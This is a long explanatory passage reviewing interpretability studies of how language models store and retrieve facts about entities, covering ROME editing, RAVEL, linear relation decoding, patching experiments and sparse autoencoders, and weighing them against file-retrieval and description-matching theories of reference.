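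For names shared by several entities, the models scored between about 0.8 and 0.9. For entities with several names, they scored from 0.66 in GPT-2 to slightly above 0.8 in the larger models. In Llama-2 7B, the vectors for the two Georgias were mixed together at layer 0 but clearly separate by layer 8.

Some of this separation doesn't require the model to identify entities. Sakata and colleagues first reduced the vectors to 20 dimensions, using a method that looks for directions that separate the entities. After the same reduction, FastText, which gives each word a fixed vector whatever the context, scored 0.61 on entities with several names, not far below GPT-2's 0.66. Even random vectors scored 0.67 on shared names, which Sakata and colleagues attribute to chance. The larger models' scores are therefore stronger evidence than GPT-2's, but they improve on these baselines by less than one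 would expect from the raw scores alone.

The model has to use context to separate the two Georgias, as it does with the two Michael Jordans, so the result is evidence against a key made only of the name. However, sentences about the country may have similar topics, so their vectors could cluster by topic even if the model had not identified which Georgia they were about.

A cluster for one entity could come from a recurring identifier or from the same attributes appearing at each mention. Among the entities that Sakata and colleagues studied, the one nearest to Tesla, Inc. was Nissan, another car manufacturer. Arbitrary identifiers alone would not explain why two car companies are close together, so this example fits a bundle of attributes, though the vectors could also contain an identifier.

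Sakata and colleagues also tested whether the model could use these vectors to distinguish similar entities. For example, they put the vector from a mention of San Diego into a prompt that asked whether X referred to San Diego or San Francisco. The wrong option was each entity's nearest neighbour. With vectors from early layers, Llama-2 13B chose correctly in about 74 per cent of cases, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did only slightly better on entities with clearer clusters, with a correlation of 0.18. If the model matches descriptions, similar entities should be harder to tell apart, but testing this properly would also require pairs of very different entities.

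Different names for the same organisation often led to different answers. Sakata and colleagues asked Llama-2 7B when organisations were founded and where they had their headquarters. An organisation's most common answer made up, on average, 71 per cent of its answers for 20 organisations whose alternative names were similar to each other, and 39 per cent for 20 whose alternative names were very different. The model gave 1847 as the founding year for "Holy Cross Brothers" and 1845 for "Brothers of Holy Cross".

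If both names had led to the same file, the model should have given the same year for each. It might have two unlinked files, or it might be using shared attributes to estimate when such an organisation was founded. The small difference between the years fits an estimate, but two separate files could also contain slightly different dates.

### Recovering a name from its vector

A file's key should contain enough information to distinguish the entity from every other entity. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested whether a model could write an entity's full name given only the vector at its last token. They gave the model this vector as input, followed by a second vector trained to make it produce names. They trained a separate version of this second vector for each layer and left the model's weights unchanged.

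The best models recovered the exact name in up to 65 per cent of cases, and middle layers gave the best results. Most of the names had at least two tokens. As a control, Morand and colleagues repeated the experiment with random three-token sequences on Phi-2, one of the best models, which recovered only 9 per cent of them. A model therefore seems to have learned many names as units rather than simply copying the preceding tokens into the last vector. A name's frequency in a large collection of training text mattered more than its number of tokens, as one would also expect if models learn frequent expressions like words.

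Hochman and colleagues rarely recovered names with *Patchscopes*. The higher rate here suggests that a vector can contain a name even when an untrained prompt fails to extract it, although the two experiments used different models, names and vectors. This result therefore weakens their evidence that the model does not identify the subject in a separate step.

A model could work out a name from a description, so recovering the name doesn't prove that the vector contains an identifier. Given enough information about a German chancellor who took office in 2005, the model could write "Angela Merkel". Morand and colleagues found that incorrect names were typically similar in meaning to the right ones, which suggests that the model uses attributes, at least when it can't recover the exact name. When the text containing the name was also available, Phi-2's success rate rose from 64 to 93 per cent.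 In ordinary use, a model can often attend to the earlier tokens, so the last vector doesn't need to store the whole name.

Some of the recovered names differ from the words in the text. In an example from *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Phi-2 processes the phrase "The City of Lights iconic landmark". The name recovered from the vector at "Lights" is "City of Lights" at layer 6 and "Paris" at layer 26. This fits two names leading to one file, but the vector could instead contain attributes of Paris from which the model infers the city's usual name.

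Morand and colleagues also compared how well different vectors preserved names and facts. Averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a name made the name easier to recover. At the input stage, where the vectors contain only the tokens themselves, the success rate rose from 33 to 51 per cent. However, the model sometimes put the tokens in the wrong order, writing "YALIT" for "ITALY".

For facts, the original vector at the last token worked better. Morand and colleagues trained a linear function on 50 landmarks to convert a landmark's vector, such as the Eiffel Tower's, into one for its country. From the converted vectors, the model named the right country for 74 per cent of other landmarks. Averaging lowered this rate, as did another method that improved the recovery of names. The information that helps a model reproduce a name therefore differs at least partly from the information that helps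 it answer questions about the entity. A subject representation can contain both, so later layers could use the name to look up more information or read the answer directly from the attributes already there.

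## How the answer is read from the subject representation

The vector at the end of "Beats Music" may contain "Apple" along with many other words, and the model still has to get "Apple" to the last token of the sentence. To see where this happens, Geva and colleagues converted each layer's attention output at that last token into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They counted an extraction event when the top-scoring token matched the model's final prediction.

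In GPT-2, the heads produced an extraction event in at least one layer for 68.2 per cent of the queries, and in about two layers per query on average. The MLP layers at the last token did so for 31.3 per cent. When Geva and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to the subject's name, the figure for the heads fell to 30.2 per cent. It was 44.4 per cent when the last token could attend only to itself and the end of the name. These two positions therefore provide much of the information the heads use, but not all of it. Words between them may have picked up information about the subject, and sometimes the answer may be predictable from the relation alone.

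The heads do more than pass on the top word in the subject representation. At an extraction event, the answer was the top word in what the heads added, but its average rank in the subject representation was 999.5. That is in the top 2 per cent of a 50,000-token vocabulary, and a few cases in which the answer ranked very low could account for much of the average. Even so, the heads usually had to promote the answer over many other words.

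Some heads seem to store the facts they extract. Each head transforms the vectors it copies with a fixed matrix of weights. Geva and colleagues found the ten words that each matrix favours most for each token of a name. For 30.2 per cent of the extraction events in GPT-2 and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, they found a head that maps a token in the name to the answer, as a head would if it turned "Beats" into "Apple". In GPT-2 these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the heads that appeared most often each held hundreds of mappings. The method is approximate because, in a real run, the heads receive enriched vectors instead of raw tokens.

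If these heads work as they appear to, part of what the model has stored about Beats Music is in the weights of later heads rather than in the vector at its name, and the model combines the two only when a question requires it. This still fits file retrieval, but a complete list of what the subject representation contains would leave out some of what the model has stored about the subject.

### Adding up support for an answer

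In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied how the model selects one answer, mainly in Pythia 2.8B, the model used in *Fact Finding*. One of their prompts is "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The residual stream maps almost linearly to a score for each token, so they could calculate how much each component adds to the score for "Italy". They also split each head's contribution by the tokens it copied from.

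"Summing Up the Facts" describes four sources that add to the scores of possible answers. In subject heads, the subject's name contributes more than ten times as much to the right answer's score as the words that express the relation. For the Colosseum, these heads raise the scores of related words such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads show the opposite ratio. When the sentence asks for a country, they raise many countries, whatever the subject is. Mixed heads draw on both parts of the sentence, and MLP layers also raise many answers of the right type.

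Subject heads often add irrelevant words. When the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of them still adds "basketball". Relation heads barely respond to the subject. Chughtai and colleagues replaced the activations of the most important relation heads with activations from other prompts, and on average the model did no worse. Their early results suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

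The invented numbers below show how the points could combine.

| Component | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Mixed heads | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MLP layers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 4.5 |

The subject heads alone would rank Rome first, and the relation heads Spain. Italy has the highest total because every source adds to its score. If these were the only three candidates, softmax would give Italy a probability of about 88 per cent, Spain 7 per cent and Rome 4 per cent.

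This looks a lot like matching a description. Each candidate gets points for being a country and for being connected with the Colosseum, just as candidates in the cluster theory get points for each property they satisfy. However, the description is of the answer, Italy, not the subject, the Colosseum. The model could find the Colosseum by its name and still choose the answer by adding up properties. Similarly, a hospital receptionist might open a record by its number and then look through it for anything that sounds like a drug.

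Chughtai and colleagues found that wrong answers matching only the relation or only the subject often rank high among a model's predictions. If the question is which country the Colosseum is in, "Spain" is a wrong answer of the first kind and "Rome" of the second. This fits a sum of separate contributions better than a lookup of the Colosseum's country, which would not raise the score of either.

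But a sum of two such properties can't be enough for every question. Albert Einstein was born in Germany and died in the United States, so both countries are connected with him. To complete "Albert Einstein was born in the country of", the model needs something that links Germany specifically to his birth. Some subject heads may help, because the relation can affect how much weight they give to the name. Chughtai and colleagues also measured only direct contributions to the scores, so their method misses any component that works by changing what later components do.

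### Reading attributes with a linear map

A file has separate entries, and a reader can consult one without the others. The best evidence that subject representations allow this comes from Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*. They tried to replace everything the model does between the subject representation s and the final vector o with one simple formula per relation:

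o ≈ βWs + b

Here W is a matrix, b is a fixed vector and β is a number that corrects the size of the result. Hernandez and colleagues calculated W by measuring how small changes in the subject representation change the model's final vector, and averaging these measurements over eight example subjects. They didn't train W to give right answers. For the relation "plays the instrument", the formula should turn the vector for Miles Davis into one that yields "trumpet", and that for a tuba player into one that yields "tuba".

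They tested 47 relations, mostly in GPT-J, and compared the formula's top word with the model's own prediction for new subjects. The two agreed on most subjects for 48 per cent of the relations. They agreed far less often when the formula was applied to the name's input vector, before enrichment. The researchers also ran the formula backwards to change the model's answers, which showed that the model uses the information the formula extracts.

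The formula failed for other relations. It never matched the model's answer for more than 6 per cent of company chief executives, although GPT-J named 69 chief executives correctly. It did worst mostly on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. The model can recall these facts, but apparently uses more complicated steps to get from the subject to the answer.

Hernandez and colleagues also used the formula to look for facts that the model doesn't state. They gave GPT-J prompts that made a false statement twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked it to complete the sentence a third time. On 11,891 such prompts, the model's top answer was correct only 2 per cent of the time. The formula, applied to the last mention of the subject, put the correct answer first 54 per cent of the time and in the top three 71 per cent of the time. So the true capital can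 often still be read from the representation of England, even when a false statement about England comes just before the name. We would expect this if the name selects the record, but it is only weak evidence against description matching, because all of England's other attributes still fit England.

The formula's success also doesn't prove that the vector contains the answer as an entry, because a matrix can itself be a lookup table. If the vector for Miles Davis contained only an identifier, W could still turn it into "trumpet", because W summarises the later layers, including any facts stored in their weights. The heads that map names to answers in GPT-2 could contribute to W in this way.

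In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found that in OLMo 3 7B, the linear formula gave the same answer as the model for 87.5 per cent of capital cities but only 7.5 per cent of people's fathers. To see what a name brings up when no particular question is asked, they built a similar map from the neutral prompt "X is known for" and checked how highly it ranked the model's answer to each question.

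The linear formula tended to work for relations whose answers ranked high on the neutral map. The correlation was 0.74 across 28 relations, and between 0.43 and 0.69 in six other models. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that the formula works when the subject's name readily evokes the answer. Gender was an exception, because a formula can do well with little information when there are only two answers.

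In some of the errors that Rohweder and colleagues found, the model seems to have confused subjects with similar names rather than similar attributes, as file retrieval predicts. For the actor Barry Sobel, the neutral map's top words included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For Rolf Thommessen, also listed as an actor, the top word was the beginning of "whistleblowing", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for work in that area. However, they report only a few such cases, and a model that has stored little about an obscure actor may have only the surname to use.

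They also tested which term of the formula represents the relation, using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The formula for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 of them. It still got 12 right when they kept its fixed vector b but took the other term, βWs, from the formula for largest cities. With b alone, it got none right. The reverse swap reduced the number of correct answers from the formula for largest cities from 12 to 8. So b mostly determines whether the formula gives the capital or the largest city, and the term that depends on the country is largely interchangeable, at least between two relations as similar as these.

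### The relation takes effect first

In the attention knockout experiments, the relation reached the last token before the subject did. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, measured the gap by patching the vector at the last token in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For example, while a model completes "The capital of France is", its last-token vector is replaced with one from another prompt. If that prompt is about the language of France and the answer changes to "French", the vector has transferred the relation. If the prompt is about the capital of Japan and the answer changes to "Tokyo", the vector has transferred the subject.

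Agarwal recorded the first of two consecutive tested layers at which each kind of transfer worked more than 40 per cent of the time. The relation reached this point 10 to 16 layers before the subject, a gap of 31 to 44 per cent of the model's depth. The gap depends on the cut-off, and at 50 per cent it shrank to 4 layers in one model. The relation came first in all four models at every cut-off from 20 to 50 per cent.

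In the middle layers, the vector at the last token represents the question but not its answer. Agarwal showed this by inserting a vector from a prompt about the language of Japan into one about the capital of France. At the best layer for each model, the answer became "French" in 79 to 86 per cent of cases and "Japanese" in at most 11 per cent. The inserted vector changed the question from capital to language, and the model answered the new question for France.

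Information about the subject is available at the subject's position many layers before it controls the answer at the last token. When Agarwal patched the vector at the subject's position in early layers, the answer changed to fit the new subject in 90 to 100 per cent of cases, compared with about 2.4 per cent for patches at the last token. In late layers, patches at the subject's position almost never changed the answer this way, while patches at the last token did so in 88 to 97 per cent of cases.

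The high success rate in early layers doesn't show that the subject's vector already contains the answer. In the very first layers, replacing the vector at "France" with the one from "Japan" is almost the same as replacing the word, so the answer would change even if the vector didn't yet contain "Tokyo" or any other fact about Japan. Many of Agarwal's prompts also ask for things like the past tense of a verb rather than facts about entities. In the test at the subject's position, both prompts always had the same relation, so the test doesn't show whether a vector from one question would work in a question about a different relation.

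### Using one representation for different questions

When the relation comes before the subject, as in "The capital of France is", the relation could affect the vector at "France". If the model still retrieves the same information about France for every question, a vector taken from a question about France's currency should still lead to the right answer when inserted into a question about its capital.

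Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, did this kind of swap in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They replaced the vectors at one subject's name in the first 15 layers with another subject's vectors, taken from a prompt about an unrelated relation. Then they compared the model's answer with the one it gives when the text itself names the new subject.

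When the relation came before the name, the answers matched in 92 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the relation, compared with 95 to 97 per cent when the name came first. Putting the relation first therefore seems to make little difference to how well the vectors work elsewhere. Wang and Xu used only facts that the models could recall with both word orders, and they checked only the first token of each answer.

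Checking whether the answer changes is a coarse test, because a swap can produce the right answer without reproducing the full effect of the new name. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*, measured that effect in more detail. One of their examples replaces SLIB with JDeveloper, another piece of software, in a question about who developed it. For JDeveloper, the correct developer is Oracle Corporation and the correct programming language is Java. They compared the probabilities of these two answers:

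c = log P(Oracle Corporation) − log P(Java)

Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce the change in c caused by replacing the name SLIB with JDeveloper. They first made the same replacement in two questions about the programming language and recorded how it changed the vectors halfway through the model. They then added the recorded changes to the vectors for the question about SLIB's developer, ran the remaining layers, and compared the resulting change in c with the one caused by replacing the name. Their baseline was the error from predicting no change in c.

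In the smallest Qwen model, with 0.5 billion parameters, the transferred changes reduced the average error by 45 per cent, from a baseline of 2.87 to 1.57. The reduction was 49 per cent in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 22 per cent in a Gemma model with 2 billion.

Much of the effect may not depend on the question. The name "JDeveloper" could make "Oracle Corporation" a more likely answer to any question, even one about a programming language. Chen and colleagues therefore separated the shift that both questions share from each question's shift towards its own answer. Suppose the new name moves the developer question 4 units towards "Oracle Corporation" and the language question 2 units. The shared shift is the average, 3 units, and each question also moves 1 unit towards its own answer.

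The baseline errors on the two questions are 4 and 2 units. If a transfer moved both questions by 3 units, it would be wrong by 1 unit on each and remove two-thirds of the total error. However, it would not reproduce any of the movement specific to each relation.

Something like this happened in the small models, where, on plain text, the transferred changes mainly reproduced the shared shift and didn't reliably reduce the error in the relation-specific part. In the small Llama model, that error rose by 11 per cent. In the larger Qwen and Llama models, the transferred changes reduced the relation-specific error by about a third on new sets of entities.

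The results also depended heavily on the format of the input. Llama and Gemma normally receive a special marker at the start of a text, but Chen and colleagues first tested them without it. Restoring the marker raised the share of the error removed in two Gemma models to between 58 and 69 per cent. Without it, none of the three small models clearly beat the no-change baseline on one of the new sets of entities. With the models' chat formatting, all three beat the baseline on the original set. If these models rely on the first token as heavily as GPT-2 does, removing the marker may have disturbed much more than recall about the subject.

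Differences between the two questions explain only part of the missing effect. Halfway through the model, other words have already picked up information from the name. When Chen and colleagues took the change that the new name causes in the same question and added it only at the name, part of the effect was still missing. Changes taken from another question did somewhat worse.

Chen and colleagues report lower figures than Wang and Xu, but the two experiments measure different things. Chen and colleagues did not limit their test to facts the models could recall. In the small models on plain text, the answers they compared had a median total probability between about 1 in 250 million and 1 in 40,000. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how well a subject representation transfers when the model has learned the fact.

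In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues recorded the change caused by the new name in prompts with no particular relation, such as "Tell me about X." They added this same change at the name in both the developer question and the language question, so any difference in how the two answers shifted had to come from the questions. In all six models, the added change brought the answers closer to the real shift for each question in most groups of questions, and did so better than random changes or the changes caused by a different new name. The result for the small Llama model was no longer significant after a correction for all the tests in the study. The later layers can thus use the same change at the name to answer two different questions. They could do this by reading two entries from a record, or by using an identifier to look up two facts stored elsewhere.

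## Changing one stored fact while the entity stays the same

If a language model recalls facts by looking up an entity, researchers should be able to change one or many of its stored facts about Beats Music, and the name should still bring up the rest. If the model matches descriptions instead, changing enough facts should make the name bring up another company's facts. Researchers have tested parts of these predictions by editing models' weights and by replacing parts of their vectors.

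### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng and colleagues followed their tracing experiments with an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the weights of a single MLP layer (layer 18 in GPT-2 XL). Geva, Schuster and colleagues had given each neuron its own key and value. ROME instead treats the activations of all the layer's neurons at a token as one key, k. The layer's second weight matrix, W, acts as a memory that maps this key to a value, Wk.

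One ROME edit makes the model treat the physicist Pierre Curie as working in medicine. ROME first computes a key for him, k*, by running the model on short random texts that end in "Pierre Curie" and averaging the neurons' activations at the last token.

In the second step, ROME searches for a new value, v*. This vector should make "medicine" a likely answer to the question about Curie's field when it replaces the layer's output at the end of his name. The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Pierre Curie is a", so that the model still treats him as the same kind of thing.

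Finally, ROME changes W so that k* produces v*, while disturbing the layer's other outputs as little as possible. For any key k, the new output is

Wk + s(k) × (v* − Wk*)

Here s(k) measures how much k overlaps with k*. For Curie's own key, s(k) is 1, so the old value cancels out and only v* remains. If another physicist's key has an overlap of 0.1, that physicist's value also shifts by a tenth of the change. ROME gives less weight to overlap in patterns of activation that are common in ordinary text.

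ROME's edit is cruder than correcting one entry in a file. The key contains nothing about the question, so layer 18 adds roughly v* whenever Curie's name comes up, whether the question is about his field, his wife or his birthplace. The edit therefore replaces everything that layer 18 adds for Curie, and his other facts survive only if v* also supports them or other layers supply them. The key may also contain more than Curie's identity, because by layer 18 the model has already added many attributes to the vector at his name.

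### Pierre Curie in medicine

The edit affected more than the sentence that Meng and colleagues used to make it. In a text about a favourite scientist, the edited model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. It also named the physician Joseph Lister as his collaborator, whereas before the edit it had described him working on radiation with his wife, Marie. The edit did not change the model's answer about another physicist, Robert Millikan, whom it wrongly called an astronomer both before and after.

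The edit doesn't imply Lister or the vaccine, since a Pierre Curie who worked in medicine could still have worked with Marie. The model seems to have added details that would suit any famous medical scientist, as we would expect if it were matching a description. But these are single examples of generated text, and a model with no stored facts about Curie's medical career has to make up details.

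Meng and colleagues also compared ROME with an edit to the attention weights in a late layer. After either edit, the model's output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. But when prompted with a question about what the Eiffel Tower is, the model with edited attention produced a description of it as a symbol of France, while the model edited with ROME described it as the symbol of Rome. ROME, which changes what the model adds at the name, therefore affected a wider range of answers. This fits the idea that the model uses the same subject representation to answer different questions.

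The test for damage to other subjects used subjects that shared the original attribute. For example, after an edit changed the model's stored location for Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow, the model was asked about other organisations based in Ankara. Across 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, the original answer remained more likely than the new one for 75.4 per cent of these subjects, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary retraining of one layer's weights reduced the figure to 40.4 per cent.

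The small drop suggests that the key distinguishes a subject from others with the same attribute. This is some evidence against matching on that attribute alone, but a university and a bank in Ankara differ in many other ways, so two universities in the same city would be a harder test.

Some edits changed what kind of thing the subject was, which Meng and colleagues call "essence drift". When they edited GPT-2 XL to make Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model sometimes still described a game, but in one text it described a standard that Microsoft had used for years for Office. This mostly didn't happen in GPT-J, a larger model. Changing the developer shouldn't turn a game into office software if the model stores facts as in a file, but it could if the model stores them as a cluster of associations, because a strong link to Microsoft could outweigh the link to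 games.

### Other facts about the same subject

The neighbour test doesn't show whether Curie keeps his own birthplace. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) directly tested what happens to an entity's other facts when one is changed. In one example, they gave the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. Prince's mother should stay the same, and Carminowe should now have Prince as a sibling. The answer to a question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records should also include Carminowe, because Prince founded the label.

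The test included only edits that had worked and facts that the model had recalled correctly beforehand, so perfect preservation would score 100 per cent. After ROME edits to GPT-2, the model correctly answered only 37.6 per cent of questions about other facts that should have stayed the same, such as who Prince's mother was, and 26.5 per cent of questions about logical consequences of the edit.

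These two results have different implications for file retrieval. A model's failure to draw consequences from an edit doesn't count against it, because changing one stored entry doesn't update the others. Meng and colleagues similarly found that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. This fits file retrieval if the Space Needle and Seattle have separate files, each with an entry about the other.

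The loss of unrelated facts is a more serious problem for file retrieval, because correcting one entry should leave the others intact. But ROME replaces a layer's entire output for the subject, so it could destroy several entries even in a well-organised record. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of GPT-2's failures after ROME edits. The model kept its original answer in 27 per cent of them, and in the rest it gave a wrong or unrelated answer or wrote something like "unknown".

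A comparison with edits made in the prompt suggests that much of the damage comes from the editing method. Cohen and colleagues put the false fact in the prompt, starting with "Imagine that", instead of changing the weights. For well-known subjects, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model then preserved 78.0 per cent of the other facts, compared with 20.6 per cent after ROME. The model can therefore often combine a new fact about a subject with the old ones. However, because the weights didn't change, this doesn't show that the model stores those facts separately.

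The edits carried over well to other names for the subject, with at least 86.8 per cent accuracy for every model and method. This fits the idea of a single file for each entity, with several names, but some of the success may come from words the names share. For example, one of the aliases for "Prince" is "Prince Roger Nelson". Since attention heads copy only from earlier tokens, the vector at "Prince" is the same in both names and would trigger the edit in both. Aliases that share no words with the original name would be better evidence for a single file.

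*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) proposes that unwanted changes come mainly from correlations in the model's vector space. ROME's formula shows how this could happen between subjects, since an edit affects other names in proportion to the overlap between their keys. If the keys contain attributes, an edit should damage similar subjects most. If they contain scrambled names, the damage should depend little on how similar the subjects are.

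### Where edits work

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether ROME's success in the middle layers confirms that the model stores facts there. They used 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Causal tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that editing methods usually change. Hase and colleagues then edited each fact at several layers and checked whether the edit worked best where tracing had found the strongest effect.

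Facts with stronger tracing effects at a layer were generally not easier to edit there. At layer 6, edits to these facts were slightly less successful (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

Part of the reason may be that there was little variation left to explain. The average success score was above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so much of the variation probably came from that layer. But the result also held for other measures, including how well edits carried over to rephrased questions. Hase and colleagues then tried other tasks, such as erasing a fact or making the model recall it from a noisy name, as in causal tracing. The tracing results still explained at most a further 3.2 per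 cent of the variation.

These results suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several others contribute. Reversing the Obama neuron could have worked this way, by cancelling the output of other neurons. Because an edit can change the model's answer without changing the stored information, a successful edit to Curie's field doesn't show that layer 18 contained his record, or that he had a record in one place.

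Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, strengthen this conclusion. They adapted methods for training a model's overall behaviour to find the best possible edit to its internal vectors at a given location. In an example where editing had seemed to confirm where a behaviour was encoded, the best edits at random locations could work as well as training the full model. They conclude that successful edits alone provide little or no evidence about where a behaviour is encoded.

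This doesn't undermine the tracing results. As Hase and colleagues point out, tracing shows which vectors carry information during a run, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer.

### Replacing one attribute in the vector

A more precise test of separate entries would change one attribute in the subject representation and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides such a test for Llama 2 7B, covering cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

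Suppose some directions in the vector at "Paris" seem to represent its continent. Huang and colleagues run the model on "Paris is in the continent of" and replace that part of the vector with the same part of the vector at "Tokyo" in "Tokyo is a large city". The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia". They then make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The final score averages how often the target attribute changes as intended and how often the other attributes stay the same.

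They compared several ways of finding the right part of the vector. Principal component analysis starts with the directions in which the vectors vary most. An adversarial probe looks for directions whose removal prevents a classifier from recognising the attribute. A neuron mask selects individual dimensions of the vector. Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) can use any mixture of dimensions and learns which directions to use by practising the replacement itself. If x is the vector for Paris, x′ is the vector for Tokyo, and P extracts the part along the learned directions, DAS produces

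x − Px + Px′

DAS and the neuron mask are trained only to change the target attribute. Huang and colleagues added multi-task versions that are also trained to keep the other attributes fixed. The table gives, as percentages, the results for a city's country, tested on cities not seen in training, and the average score across all five entity types.

| Method | Country changed | Other attributes kept | Average score, all types |
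|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 58.6 | 36.3 | 39.5 |
| Adversarial probe | 55.8 | 38.2 | 48.8 |
| Neuron mask | 70.6 | 44.8 | 52.2 |
| Multi-task neuron mask | 73.0 | 58.6 | 53.7 |
| DAS | 83.8 | 30.1 | 56.5 |
| Multi-task DAS | 65.6 | 82.7 | 60.1 |

Replacing the entire vector scored 40.5 per cent on average. Multi-task DAS did best, and often made the model place a city in a different country without changing the city's other attributes. Plain DAS changed the country more often but kept the other attributes less than a third of the time, so the directions that are best at changing the country also carry a lot of other information.

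Some pairs of attributes were especially hard to separate, including country and language, and latitude and longitude. All five methods that learned from labelled examples had trouble with the same pairs, so the difficulty probably comes from the model. The vector might contain one piece of information used for both attributes, or later layers might derive the language from the country.

In *RAVEL*, Huang and colleagues count it as a failure if changing the country of Paris to Japan also changes the city's language to Japanese. Cohen and colleagues would count the change of language as a correct consequence of the move. A low score in *RAVEL* can therefore mean that the model draws sensible inferences, and a high score can mean that it treats related facts as separate entries.

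The method also worked much better for shared attributes than for individual ones. For laureates not in its training data, multi-task DAS changed the field of the prize in 58 per cent of cases but the year of birth in only 2 per cent. Similarly, a simple classifier using the vectors at layer 7 correctly predicted the prize field of 82 per cent of new laureates but the birth year of only 1 per cent. For laureates in its training data, it predicted the right birth year almost every time, even in new sentences.

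The classifier had probably learned to recognise each familiar laureate and memorised their birth year. If so, the vector contains enough to identify the person but doesn't encode the year in the same way for everyone. This would fit later layers using an identifier to look up the birth year, although a distinctive combination of shared attributes could also identify each laureate. The model could also represent the year at another token or layer, since Huang and colleagues examined only the last token of each name.

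### An experiment closer to Kripke's case

ROME and *RAVEL* change one attribute at a time, whereas in Kripke's case the attributes with the most weight belong to somebody else.

Researchers could create a similar conflict by replacing many attributes at once. In the vector at the end of "Paris", they could replace the country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude with Tokyo's, keep whatever else identifies Paris, and ask which river runs through the city. The model should answer "the Seine" if it uses an identifier to retrieve a file, but name a river in Tokyo if it matches the attributes. The researchers would first have to check that the vector doesn't already contain the Seine, because then the model wouldn't need to look it up.

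Present methods are probably too imprecise to replace six of a city's attributes without replacing the city itself. On new cities, multi-task DAS made the intended change 57.1 per cent of the time on average and left other attributes unchanged 89.8 per cent of the time. If the six replacements worked independently, all of them would succeed in about 3 per cent of cases, and an attribute outside the six would stay unchanged in about 52 per cent. The attributes are related, so the true figures would differ. Learning one set of directions for all six might work better, but those directions could also contain the information that identifies the city, and the experiment would then replace Paris with Tokyo altogether.

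Researchers could instead edit the weights. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) notes that editing studies typically change only one relation per subject. It introduces "same-subject editing", which changes several relations of one subject together. With ROME, these edits can interfere with each other because they all use the same key, and a layer can't map one key to two different values. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) cites a method for handling such conflicts.

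Same-subject editing is close to replacing most of what a model stores about Gödel while keeping his name. For the full Schmidt test, researchers would also have to give the removed attributes to Schmidt without changing what the early layers retrieve for "Gödel". They could then ask the model about facts they hadn't edited, such as Gödel's birthplace.

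## What sparse autoencoder features for entities add

An experiment like the Schmidt test has to change the attributes in a vector without changing whatever identifies the entity. The methods compared in *RAVEL* can separate some attributes, but researchers have to choose the attributes and collect labelled examples first. A sparse autoencoder learns to break a model's vectors into features without a list of attributes or labelled examples, and some of these features respond mainly to one person or place.

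### How a sparse autoencoder learns features

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in March 2024. Each autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. For a vector x, the encoder calculates how active feature i is:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the feature's encoder direction and bᵢ is a constant. The decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up the active features, each with its own decoder direction dᵢ:

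x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Training adjusts the directions and constants to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over many tokens:

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|d₁| + f₂|d₂| + …)

The squared term measures the error in the rebuilt vector. The rest penalizes feature activations, so that the autoencoder uses few features for any one token. The penalty includes the length of each decoder direction because training could otherwise reduce it by making activations tiny and directions very long. Nobody specifies what the features should stand for, so researchers work that out afterwards from the texts that activate them.

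Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the model's vectors. The rebuilt vectors therefore lacked up to 35 per cent of the variance, which could include some of the information that identifies an entity.

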